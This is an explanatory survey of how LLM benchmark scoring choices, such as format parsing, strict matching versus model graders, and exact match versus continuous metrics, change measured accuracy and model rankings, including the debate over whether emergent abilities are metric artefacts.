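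*Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026), a study of small models trained further on worked procedures, scored most of its 200 tasks by looking for a line beginning with "ANSWER:". Before the extra training, the 4-billion-parameter model got 0 out of 200, though spot checks showed it reasoning its way to correct answers. If the study had reported the rise from zero after training, much of the apparent gain in skill could have been the model learning to write that line. The study therefore used a language model to regrade the untrained model's answers.

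Whether the prompt stated the format clearly should matter too. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) rates test designs on a scale and gives its worst rating when an ambiguous format makes a functionally correct answer fail. Under that scale, the placeholder in CyberMetric is the benchmark's fault. The benchmark is less to blame when a model ignores a clear request for a single letter.

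In a multi-task benchmark, a single formatting habit can lower the score on every task. Suppose two models both know the answers to 80% of the questions on each of eight tasks, but the evaluator can't parse 10% of the second model's answers, whether right or wrong. The averages are 80% and 72%. If the eight tasks were instead scored on content alone and a ninth tested formatting, where the models scored 100% and 90%, the averages would be 82.2% and 81.1%, and the gap would shrink from 8 points to about 1. The 8-point gap is the right measure for a user whose software needs every answer in the specified form, and the smaller gap is better for someone who will read the answers.

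For the strongest models, the dispute may matter little when the prompts are clear. In *EverydayBench*, 1 of 308 runs by frontier models broke the required format, compared with 33 of 462 by low-cost models. Faults in the evaluation software can still lower frontier models' scores, as happened when GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on SecEval.

Reporting format and content separately avoids having to settle the argument. NAAIMES advises evaluators to measure the components of an ability separately, and to read transcripts of failed runs, where formatting errors are visible. *Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025), a study of English and Bengali tests, defines a response error rate, the share of outputs that do not begin with any of the permitted answers. Exact match, as that study uses it, can then be split into two factors:

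exact match = (1 − response error rate) × accuracy on the readable answers

A model with an exact match of 45% and a response error rate of 40% was right on 75% of its readable answers, while a model with the same exact match and no response errors was right on only 45%. The two models therefore need different improvements.

The 75% may still differ from the score the first model would have got with perfect formatting, because the unreadable answers may have been worse than the rest. The counts give only a range for that score, from c/n if every unreadable answer were wrong to (c + n − v)/n if every one were right. For the first model, the range is 45% to 85%. For Gemma-4 on the CTI-Bench task, it is 0.2% to 100%, which is reason to discard the run.

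Some failures are hard to classify even when a benchmark reports format compliance separately from content. *WORTH Benchmark* (2026), a small pilot on finding evidence, reports the two separately and excludes unusable runs from the content score instead of giving them zero. It excluded 3 of 40 runs in its second episode. One was unreadable, but the other two were well-formed and cited evidence that did not exist. Inventing evidence looks more like a failure of content, so a zero would have been fairer for those two.

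## How far do rankings move when the same answers are scored differently?

Rescoring studies show most clearly how much a ranking depends on the scoring rule. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, Pall (2026) rescored the answers of 12 models and found no sign that the rankings under the two main rules agreed.

### Strict matching and a model grader

Pall's benchmark has 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, each with a passage that contains the information needed. The models have to find a rule (174 questions), calculate an amount (92), work out dates or the order of events (78), or decide whether two passages contradict each other (62).

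The first scoring rule, which Pall calls strict, accepts an answer that matches the reference answer after text normalisation, shares enough words with it, or contains exactly the same numbers. The name is a little misleading, since an answer with the wrong year can pass the word-overlap test. The second rule uses a model grader, phi4-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter Microsoft model from a different family than any of the tested models. It compared each answer with the reference, with instructions to ignore formatting and accept rounding within 1%. The contradiction questions, which need only a yes or no, kept their strict score under both rules.

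Pall also calculated a third score, which counts an answer as right if either rule accepts it. An evaluator who sends only the rejected answers to a grader gets this score. The table shows six of the 12 models, with ranks in brackets. Tied models share a rank, and the next model takes the following number.

| Model | Strict | Rejected answers that the grader accepted | Accepted answers that the grader rejected | Grader | Either |
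|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.7 (1) | 28 | 28 | 89.7 (9) | 96.6 (5) |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 83.7 (3) | 58 | 38 | 88.7 (10) | 98.0 (1) |
| Kimi K2 | 81.5 (5) | 66 | 18 | 93.3 (5) | 97.8 (2) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78.8 (6) | 62 | 28 | 87.2 (11) | 94.1 (8) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1 (10) | 83 | 7 | 94.8 (1) | 96.6 (5) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 75.1 (12) | 93 | 23 | 92.4 (7) | 98.0 (1) |

Spearman's rho between the strict ranking and the grader's is −0.27, and Kimi K2 is the only one of the 12 models with the same rank in both. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the same accuracy under both rules but falls from first under strict scoring to ninth under the grader, because the other models gained. DeepSeek-R1-Distill is last under strict scoring but ties for first when an answer counts as correct if either method accepts it, since the grader accepted 93 of the 99 answers that strict scoring marked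 wrong.

Pall read a sample of rescued answers and found three common patterns. Some models wrote "50%" where the reference had "fifty per cent", some put their calculation before the result, and some gave a shorter version of the reference. The prompts encouraged the second pattern by instructing models to give only the answer but also to show their steps on calculations.

After accounting for the task and the model, Pall found that answer length, which seems the obvious explanation for the changes in rank, did not predict which rejections the grader would overturn. The paper gives no figures for this test, so it is hard to judge how strong a relationship the test could have missed.

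### How much of this result is solid

The correlation of −0.27 is not statistically significant, since two unrelated rankings of 12 models would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about 39% of the time. A rough 95% interval runs from −0.7 to 0.4, so close agreement is unlikely, but the study doesn't show that the grader reversed the ranking.

The margins between ranks are also small. The top six models by the grader's scores are within seven answers of one another, and under the either-verdict rule only 16 answers separate first from last. Under strict scoring, all 12 models were right on 143 questions and all were wrong on another five, so more than a third of the questions do not separate any two models.

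The grader's instructions also affect the rankings. When Pall repeated the grading with a tolerance of 0.1% and then with none, the correlation with strict scoring stayed between −0.32 and −0.13, but seven models moved four or more places across the three versions. LLaMA-3.3-70B was third with no tolerance and tenth with 1%, and 11 of the 12 models scored higher with no tolerance than with 1%. A grader that applied its instructions consistently would not accept more answers when told to be stricter, so the wording must have affected phi4-mini's grading in some other way.

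The models also had different output limits, ranging from 200 to 2,048 tokens, with no explicit limit for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The software stored only the first 200 to 500 characters of each answer. About 31% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's graded answers reached that cut-off, which could account for some of the 28 that it lost to the grader. On the 190 questions where no model's answer was cut, Pall found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill was still last under strict scoring and tied for first under the either-verdict rule.

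DeepSeek-R1-Distill's jump from last to first did not recur when Pall collected new answers from 11 of the models with a uniform limit of 512 tokens. Under strict scoring, ten of them moved by at most 4.2 points, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill rose from 75.1% to 85.7%, which put it second. Pall could not establish why, and the outside service that ran the model may have changed in the meantime. The original jump shows how much a lenient rule can raise a model's rank, but it comes from one set of answers and is poor evidence about this particular model.

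### Two code benchmarks exchange their rules

In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) rescored GSO (102 tasks) and SWE-fficiency (498 tasks), two benchmarks that test whether AI agents can make existing software run faster. Eight submissions, each combining the same agent software with a different model, appear on both leaderboards.

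Both benchmarks compare the agent's code change with a reference change, but they turn the comparison into a score differently. GSO reports the share of tasks on which the agent's change is correct and at least as fast as the reference. SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speedup by the reference speedup on each task, which gives a ratio r, and takes the harmonic mean over N tasks:

score = N / (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_N)

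Any ratio below 0.001 counts as 0.001. A task on which the agent matches the reference adds 1 to the denominator, while a task counted as 0.001 adds 1,000. An agent that matched the reference on 497 tasks and got 0.001 on one would score 498/1,497, or 33%. Under GSO's rule, the same results would score 99.8%.

The official GSO and SWE-fficiency rankings have a Spearman's rho of 0.45 and order 9 of the 28 pairs of submissions differently. GPT-5 is seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency. When Chen and colleagues applied GSO's rule to the stored SWE-fficiency results, the correlation with the GSO ranking rose to 0.76 and the disagreements fell to 6. When they applied SWE-fficiency's rule to the available GSO results, the correlation fell to 0.24 and the disagreements rose to 11.

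Using the same rule on both benchmarks therefore helped in one direction and hurt in the other. The harmonic mean probably explains the difference, because it makes a ranking depend on a few bad failures. On SWE-fficiency, each submission's ten worst tasks make up 58.5% to 82.8% of its denominator. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first even though one task made up a third of its denominator. When the researchers raised the floor to 0.5, so that no task could add more than 2 to the denominator, it fell to third and six of the eight submissions changed rank. Whether one disastrous result should count that heavily depends on the user, and someone who deploys these changes automatically might want it to.

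With only eight submissions, a rank correlation must reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level, so only the correlation of 0.76 is significant. The six disagreements that remain under GSO's rule must come from the tasks and the agents' results, since the scoring was then identical.

### When metrics disagree about the same text

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ranks 39 models with several metrics per task. Its score for summaries is the average of four metrics. Two of them, BERTScore and SemScore, compare the summary with a reference through numerical representations of their meaning. The third measures factual correctness by having a model grader break both texts into separate claims and calculate an F1 over the claims. The fourth is the share of the output that is in German.

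Mistral Large 3 ranked first overall, on SemScore and on factual correctness, but 16th on BERTScore. GPT-OSS 120B ranked second on factual correctness and 29th on BERTScore. Length explains the disagreement here. BERTScore compares each summary with its reference token by token, so extra sentences lower precision. The factual-correctness grader condensed long summaries into about as many claims as short ones, so padding did not lower their scores. Only six of the 39 models wrote summaries more than three times as long as the references, and the two metrics ranked the other models consistently. For those six, BERTScore is useful to someone who wants short summaries but not to someone checking facts.

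The disagreement also varies by task. In question answering, GPT-OSS 120B ranked first on factual correctness but 17th on faithfulness, which measures whether the source passage supports the answer's claims. In topic extraction, where the model lists a few topics, the two metrics ranked the same model first and had a rank correlation of 0.91.

Some of these ranks don't reliably separate the models. Dalerci and colleagues resampled the test data to compute confidence intervals for the combined scores. In summarisation, no other model's interval overlapped with the leader's, but in question answering 15 did. A fall from first place to tenth in question answering could therefore be due to chance.

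### Even and uneven scoring errors

Scoring errors change a ranking when they affect some models more than others. Let a be a model's true accuracy, r the share of its correct answers that the rule rejects, and w the share of its wrong answers that the rule accepts. Then:

measured accuracy = a × (1 − r) + (1 − a) × w

If r and w are the same for every model, this simplifies to w + a × (1 − r − w). As long as r + w is less than 1, measured accuracy rises with true accuracy. The scores change and the gaps between models shrink, but the order stays the same, apart from chance.

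Suppose models A, B and C have true accuracies of 80%, 76% and 72%, and a scoring rule never accepts a wrong answer. In one case, the rule rejects 10% of each model's correct answers. In another, it rejects 20% of A's correct answers, 10% of B's and none of C's.

| Model | True accuracy | Even errors | Uneven errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80.0 | 72.0 | 64.0 |
| B | 76.0 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| C | 72.0 | 64.8 | 72.0 |

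The uneven rule reverses the ranking, but the three models' average score is almost the same in both cases (68.4 and 68.1), so an evaluator who looked only at the average would not notice the reversal. A smaller difference in rejection rates can also change the ranking. If the rule rejects 10% of B's correct answers, A falls behind B once the rule rejects more than 14.5% of A's.

*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on a European language model, includes a small comparison that shows errors of this kind. The team gave three other models 100 questions from each of four tests and asked them to end their answers with "the answer is X". They scored the answers by pattern matching and also had a person check them. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. Each cell gives the accuracy from pattern matching, then the accuracy from the human check.

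| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 84 / 89 | 79 / 85 | 80 / 80 |
| MMLU-Pro | 56 / 66 | 59 / 73 | 59 / 59 |
| GSM8K | 57 / 92 | 59 / 90 | 82 / 93 |
| GPQA | 42 / 50 | 54 / 62 | 46 / 46 |

On MMLU, Qwen3 was five points ahead of Gemma 3 when a human scored the answers and one point behind when they were scored by pattern matching. A one-point gap is one question out of 100 and would mean nothing by itself, but pattern matching favoured Gemma 3 over both other models on all four tests, because Gemma 3 kept closer to the requested wording. Pattern matching's errors were most uneven across models on GSM8K, where the human scored the three models within three points of one another and pattern matching put them up to 25 points apart. If pattern matching accepted no wrong answers there, it rejected about 38% of Llama's correct answers, 34% of Qwen3's and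 12% of Gemma 3's.

The much larger comparison by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also fits the formula. For the 13 Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models they list, extraction and matching rules lowered scores on questions about a passage by 23 points on average, but changed ranks among all 36 tested models by an average of only 3.3 places. On multiple choice, scores fell by just 9 points on average, but ranks changed by 5.6 places. Losses on the passage questions ranged from 12 to 31 points, while on multiple choice six models lost about a point or less and five lost 13 or more.

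Rankings shift unevenly partly because some models follow the required format more often than others. In mathematics, Llama 3 70B usually left out the required ending and dropped 13 places. Qwen3 32B left it out only about 20% of the time. It lost 10 points of accuracy but rose almost three places, because many of its competitors lost more.

### Does one model grader for every task solve the problem?

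A model grader can recognise a correct answer in almost any format, so using the same one throughout should remove most of these uneven errors. It would also replace a mixture of exact match, F1 and pattern matching with a single scoring method.

The evidence for model graders on short answers is encouraging. Pall cites Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), who studied extractive question answering, where the answer is a phrase from a passage. Exact match correlated with human judgments at only 0.22 and F1 at 0.40, while model graders reached up to 0.85. In *EuroLLM-22B*, the average verdict of three model graders was within two points of the human's score for every model on all four tests, and it ranked the models in the same order as the human on each test.

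However, a grader's accuracy depends on the task. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues checked several scoring methods against labels from the large model grader that had closely matched their human annotators. The table gives the percentage of each method's verdicts that matched those labels. SQuAD v2 and CoQA consist of questions about passages.

| Scoring method | MMLU | MATH | SQuAD v2 | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
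| Extraction and matching rules | 88.1 | 73.3 | 72.3 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B as grader | 50.2 | 58.7 | 62.7 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3 14B as grader | 98.6 | 93.6 | 81.1 | 80.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B as grader | 98.3 | 94.1 | 81.1 | 90.0 |
| BERT-as-a-Judge | 98.5 | 93.7 | 89.3 | 88.2 |

Qwen3 14B graded almost all MMLU answers correctly but misgraded nearly one in five answers to passage questions. The smallest grader did no better than a coin toss on MMLU, far worse than the simple rules it would replace. If a benchmark suite used one of these graders for every task, its scores would be much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

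BERT-as-a-Judge, which the researchers propose, is a small classifier with 210 million parameters that predicts whether an answer is correct from the question, the answer and the reference. It is about as accurate as graders up to 70 times its size and takes about 200 milliseconds per answer on a laptop processor. The comparison somewhat favors it because it was trained on about a million labels from the same large model that labeled the test set. The other graders had no such chance to learn that model's preferences.

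Using the grader only when the rules find no answer takes less compute. On multiple choice, this raised agreement with the labels from 88.8% to 90.5%, compared with 97.7% when the grader judged every answer. Most errors on these tasks occurred when the rules had extracted something, so those responses never went to the grader.

### Graders make uneven errors too

In Pall's study, a second grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged 874 of the answers that strict matching had rejected. It agreed with the main grader, phi4-mini, on 80% of them. Pall then read the 174 disputed answers and sided with Gemini on 57% and with phi4-mini on 43%. On a separate sample of 64 answers where the scoring methods did not conflict, Pall agreed with 89% of the verdicts. Two volunteers who didn't know which model or grader was involved read 62 of the disputed answers and agreed with Pall on more than 80%.

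Fourteen of the disputed answers came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill. The main grader had accepted ten of them, and Pall judged seven of those ten to be wrong. These cases were chosen for their difficulty, so the same proportion can't be extended to all 93 of the model's rescued answers. But only 16 answers separate first place from last, so even a few mistaken acceptances could affect the ranking.

A hand check of 28 of Gemini's verdicts found three errors. In each one, the grader accepted a calculation with sound intermediate steps but a wrong final result, such as 19,000 crore rupees where the reference had 33,000. This leniency probably favors models that show their work over models that give only a number.

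Dalerci and colleagues tested whether the choice of grader matters for longer texts. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 each scored the same 200 outputs on every metric that needs a grader. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By convention, 0.67 or higher is acceptable. Agreement on factual correctness was 0.68 for question answering but 0.55 for summaries, and agreement on the other metrics ranged from 0.42 to 0.55.

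Rerunning the same grader makes its scores look more reliable than they are. Over ten runs, a single grader's scores for an output had a standard deviation of about 0.05, while scores from the three graders varied two to four times as much. GPT-4o mini gave the lowest faithfulness score on 90% of the outputs, because it usually required the passage to state a claim explicitly.

The graders disagreed about which outputs were better, with average rank correlations between 0.43 and 0.68. The ranking would have stayed the same if GPT-4o mini had only been equally stricter with every model. Those correlations are for single outputs, and averages over hundreds of outputs would probably agree better. Human annotators often disagree too, and Dalerci and colleagues cite alpha values of 0.4 to 0.7 for them on similar tasks. For summaries, there may therefore be no much firmer standard to compare a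 grader with.

Graders can also favour their own model's writing. Earlier research that Pall cites found this bias, and also that graders prefer longer answers and are influenced by the order in which answers appear. Dalerci and colleagues found no significant self-preference in their three graders, but they had only 40 outputs from each grader's own model for each metric, which is too few to rule out a small effect.

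An evaluator who relies on a grader therefore needs its error rate for each model, because an overall rate can hide differences that affect the ranking. A grader that is 97.5% accurate overall could wrongly reject 4% of one model's answers and 1% of another's, enough to hide a three-point lead. Measuring these error rates requires checking many answers by hand. With 100 hand-checked correct answers per model, a rejection rate of 10% has a standard error of 3 points, so even a difference between 10% and 20% would only just be detectable.

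## Can the metric make an ability look sudden or absent?

Exact match can mislead even when it scores every answer accurately. A long answer counts only if every part is right, so a model can improve for a long time while its score stays near zero.

### Why exact match hides gradual progress

Suppose a reference answer has ten tokens, and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the whole answer is right is p multiplied by itself ten times, or for an answer of L tokens:

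exact match = p^L

| Probability of each token being right | Average number of wrong tokens in ten | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

If token errors are independent, raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three wrong tokens from the average ten-token answer and adds 11 points to exact match. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.99 removes about two more and adds almost 80 points.

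The model in the top row gets about one answer in 1,000 fully right. On a test of 500 questions, it would score exactly zero about 61% of the time, and an evaluator would probably conclude that it couldn't do the task at all. The evaluator would need about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer. Answer length matters just as much. With p at 0.95, the exact-match score is 77% for five-token answers and 8% for fifty-token answers.

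The independence assumption is wrong in practice. A model that starts with the wrong name will usually get the rest of the name wrong too. In the extreme case, a model gets all ten tokens right on 80% of the questions and all ten wrong on the others. Its p is 0.80, so the formula predicts an exact-match score of 11%, but the true score is 80%. Questions also differ in difficulty. If p is 1.0 on half of them and 0.8 on the other half, the average is 0.9 and the formula predicts 35%, but the true score is 55%. Real scores are therefore often higher than p^L, and the formula works best for uniform tasks such as arithmetic.

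### The claim that abilities appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. In their graphs, scores typically stay near chance over a wide range of model sizes, then rise steeply. On arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tasks, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until 68 billion. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better. The claim that such abilities are unpredictable worried safety researchers, because dangerous ones might also appear without warning.

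Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact match on long answers can make small improvements look like a jump. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss, which falls as a model gives the correct answer a higher probability, improved at model sizes where the usual metrics were flat. They still thought the metric was at best an incomplete explanation, since jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

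### Changing the metric on purpose

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the metric was the main cause. They started from the observation that loss usually falls smoothly as models grow, and assumed for illustration that it follows a power law in the number of parameters N:

loss per token = (N / c)^α, with α below zero

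p = exp(−loss per token)

Suppose α is −0.5 and five models each have ten times as many parameters as the one before, starting at N = c. Their p values are 0.37, 0.73, 0.90, 0.97 and 0.99. On ten-token answers, their exact match scores are 0%, 4%, 37%, 73% and 90%. Although p increases smoothly with model size, the exact match scores make the last three models look as if they had acquired an ability that the first two lacked.

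The researchers then collected answers from four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When only a fully correct answer counted, scores on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance (the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to turn the output into the reference answer), scores improved smoothly with size. With only four models, though, it is hard to judge how smooth the curve is.

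With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance under the all-or-nothing metric, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^L predicts. This is good evidence that the small models' apparent inability came partly from tests with too few questions to detect rare successes.

The researchers also created jumps where nobody had reported any. Small networks that compress and reconstruct images made steadily smaller errors as they grew. When the researchers counted only reconstructions with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Image classifiers showed the same pattern when they got credit only for labeling several images in a row correctly.

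"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" looks for sudden gains across BIG-Bench using an emergence score, which divides a model family's total gain by the size of its typical step from one model to the next. Model scores of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 give an emergence score of 4, while 0, 0, 1, 2 and 40 give 40. At most five of the suite's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei compiled by hand, more than 92% appeared under two metrics, exact match and accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

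That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it doesn't account for how many tasks use each metric. If most tasks use those two metrics, most jumps will occur under them whatever the cause. The researchers' point about chance is more persuasive. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, there are nearly 90,000 combinations to check for a jump, and some will show one by chance.

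Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper makes the more limited claim that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and it does not rule out that language models can have real ones.

### Thresholds in multiple-choice questions

The formula p^L doesn't explain jumps on multiple-choice questions, where the model makes a single choice. Accuracy hides progress there in another way, because the model gets nothing for a question until the correct option overtakes the others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, describes this with a hidden score Z that improves smoothly with model size s and a threshold τ that it has to pass:

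accuracy at size s = probability that Z is above τ

How sharp the resulting curve is depends on how similar the questions are. Suppose the threshold is 3, and the average hidden score rises from 1 to 5 as models grow. If the scores on individual questions are normally distributed around the average, accuracy develops like this:

| Average hidden score | Similar questions (standard deviation 0.5) | Varied questions (standard deviation 2) |
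|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 16% |
| 2 | 2% | 31% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 69% |
| 5 | 100% | 84% |

The threshold therefore produces a sudden jump in the score only if many questions cross it at about the same model size, which is likely if they all depend on one skill, such as answering with a letter. In experiments by Gu and colleagues, a model scored at chance on MMLU with letters while its score in the cloze formulation was already rising.

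The obvious remedy is a continuous metric, which changes a little whenever the model's probabilities change a little. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities for all the options:

Brier score = sum over options of (y − probability)², where y is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others

Lower is better. LaMDA's jumps on several BIG-Bench tasks disappeared when they used this instead of accuracy.

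However, the Brier score can improve without the model learning anything about the questions. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25², or 0.75. A model that always puts 0.7 on an arbitrary option and 0.1 on each of the others averages 1.02. If its probabilities gradually even out, its score improves smoothly from 1.02 to 0.75 while its accuracy stays at chance.

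*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in real models. The team trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters and tested them on 12 datasets. On eight datasets, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam collection C-Eval, and GSM8K in English and Chinese), scores stayed at chance until the training loss fell to about 2.2. On MMLU and C-Eval, the Brier score improved before that point but was no better than the 0.75 of a uniform guess. The probability of the correct answer, another continuous metric, also began to improve only at that point.

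Du and colleagues conclude that continuous metrics can't remove the tipping point. This is a fair objection to the idea that every jump is an artefact, though they found a sudden start followed by a gradual climb. Learning the answer format could also explain part of their result on the exam questions. It can't explain their result on GSM8K, where models write out a number, but the researchers scored GSM8K only by exact match.

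Schaeffer himself later found limits to continuous metrics. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tracked scores on individual questions across five families of models. On ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer rose with training compute, with a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they divided the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the listed options, that share fell to about 40%. The share was about as low for the Brier score and lower for accuracy.

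This is because these metrics also depend on the probabilities the model gives the wrong options. A model that gives the correct option out of four a probability of 0.4 is right if the others get 0.2 each, and wrong if one of them gets 0.6. The probabilities of the wrong options vary a lot as models grow, and the variation doesn't average out over many questions.

### Sharp changes that remain

Some sharp differences between models remain under continuous metrics. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. For each model size, they trained 200 models that differed only in their random starting point and the order of the training data. The results formed two clusters, one of models that succeeded and one of models that failed. As size increased, the share of successful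 models grew mostly gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

They then replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any single token of the answer, and the two clusters remained. Two clusters also appeared on MMLU when they reset the final layers of Qwen2.5 (0.5B) to random values and trained 80 copies further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, one cluster scored near 0% because those models couldn't handle the multiple-choice format, and the other scored 25% or more. Large models trained from scratch may behave differently from these partly reset ones. But evaluators usually see only one model of each size, so a jump between two sizes may be partly due to chance differences between training runs.

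A smooth average can also hide real jumps. If a task needs ten skills and a model acquires each one suddenly but at a different time, its average score rises in ten small steps that look like a slope. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for such steps in a model learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the examples by how their loss changed during training separated the digit positions. When they also split the loss by the direction in which the model's weights moved, they could identify when the model learned to carry a digit.

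*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous statistics, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same point in training. These statistics describe the model's language, so they show that a model can change suddenly during training, but not that its benchmark score will jump.

A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported jumps. Researchers still don't know which jumps reflect a real change inside the model. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, argue that the shape of a benchmark curve can't settle this, and that researchers need to find a mechanism in the model that explains the ability. They note that most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list have not been tested this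 way. *From Approximation to Emergence* has more useful advice for benchmark users, recommending that they check whether a jump persists under a continuous metric, different prompts and a breakdown by difficulty.

### Which metric helps during training?

Developers need to see gradual progress when they compare training data. Training a large model on each candidate dataset is too expensive, so they train small models and pick the data that gives the best one. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues asked which evaluation setup is most useful for this. They used 26 models that differed only in their training text, each with 2 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens of Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. They tested 11 saved versions of each model, from early to late in training, on 80 tasks in the four languages.

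They judged each setup by three criteria:

- **Monotonicity:** the score should rise as training continues, measured by Spearman's rho between the two.
- **Non-randomness:** the best model should finish well above chance, measured as the gap divided by the typical variation between a model's last five saved versions.
- **Ranking consistency:** the order of the models should not keep changing, measured by Kendall's tau between neighbouring points in training.

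They varied eight choices, including the metric, the formulation, the number of solved examples and the way of combining tasks. They compared pairs of setups that differed in only one choice and counted how often each option did better on the three criteria. They repeated the analysis with three larger models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each option won.

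| Option | 2-billion-parameter models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 93 | 63 |
| Accuracy | 6 | 37 |
| Cloze formulation | 76 | 61 |
| Multiple-choice formulation | 20 | 38 |

Answer probability is the probability of the correct answer alone, usually adjusted for length, without comparison with the other options. Its advantage at the smaller size fits the finding that scores are erratic because of the probabilities on wrong options. Accuracy recovered for the larger models mainly because it rose more reliably with training. It won 53% of the comparisons on monotonicity, up from 9% at the smaller size, while answer probability fell from 92% to 44%. Once a model is well above chance, enough questions presumably change from wrong to right for accuracy to rise as the model improves.

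Five solved examples were better than none at both sizes, and several prompts were better than one. Correcting for answer length by characters had a small advantage. The researchers combined the best option for each choice into one setup, which ranked sixth among the 264 setups available in all four languages. Evaluators can therefore make the choices one at a time with little loss.

Getting several of them wrong can matter a great deal. Qian and colleagues ranked six Norwegian models under two setups, both of which used five examples and took the best result over several prompts:

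| Choice | Setup A | Setup B |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Cloze | Multiple-choice |
| Length correction | None | Per character |
| Metric | Accuracy | Answer probability |
| Rescaling | Relative to chance level | By each task's mean and spread |
| Combining tasks | Average of category averages | Average of all tasks |

Kendall's tau between the two rankings was −0.6, so 12 of the 15 pairs of models were in opposite order. The model trained on MADLAD-400, a collection of web text, came first under setup A and last under setup B. Two models trained on machine-translated text moved from the bottom under setup A to the top under setup B. A developer would have chosen native Norwegian text using setup A but translations using setup B.

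With only six models, the correlation between two unrelated rankings would be at least this far from zero about 14% of the time, so the result shows serious disagreement but not a reliable reversal. It also doesn't isolate the metric's effect, since five choices changed together. Setup B is an odd combination for models this small, which mostly haven't learned to answer with letters. A model that gives each of the four letters a probability of 0.2 scores 0.2 without knowing anything, while a model that gives 0.05 to the correct letter and 0.02 to each of the others chooses correctly but scores only 0.05. Setup B may therefore reward a model more for tending to write a letter than for knowing the answer.

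Qian and colleagues also point out that nobody knows which setup is best. A score can rise steadily and rank models consistently while measuring something narrow, such as fluency. Their three criteria probably favour continuous metrics, because small changes in probability are easier to track than occasional changes from wrong to right. The comparison with larger models includes only three models, so they call those differences suggestive.

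### When a partly right answer is useless

An all-or-nothing metric is still the right one when only a fully correct answer is useful. A phone number with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person, and a program with one wrong line may not run. Partial credit can mislead in such cases. For example, the sum of 4,371 and 2,456 is 6,827. If every digit is a token, the answers 6,828 and 5,827 are both at an edit distance of 1 from the correct sum, although the first is off by one and the second by a thousand, and neither would be usable in accounting.

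For a user who needs all L steps of a task to be right, the steep curve of p^L, where p is the accuracy on each step, reflects a real change in usefulness. On a ten-step job, a model that gets 80% of steps right finishes about one job in nine, and a model that gets 99% right finishes nine in ten. A model goes from useless to useful over a short range of p, even though its accuracy on each step improves gradually. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo accept that the best metric depends on what people want, and recommend continuous metrics mainly for forecasting.

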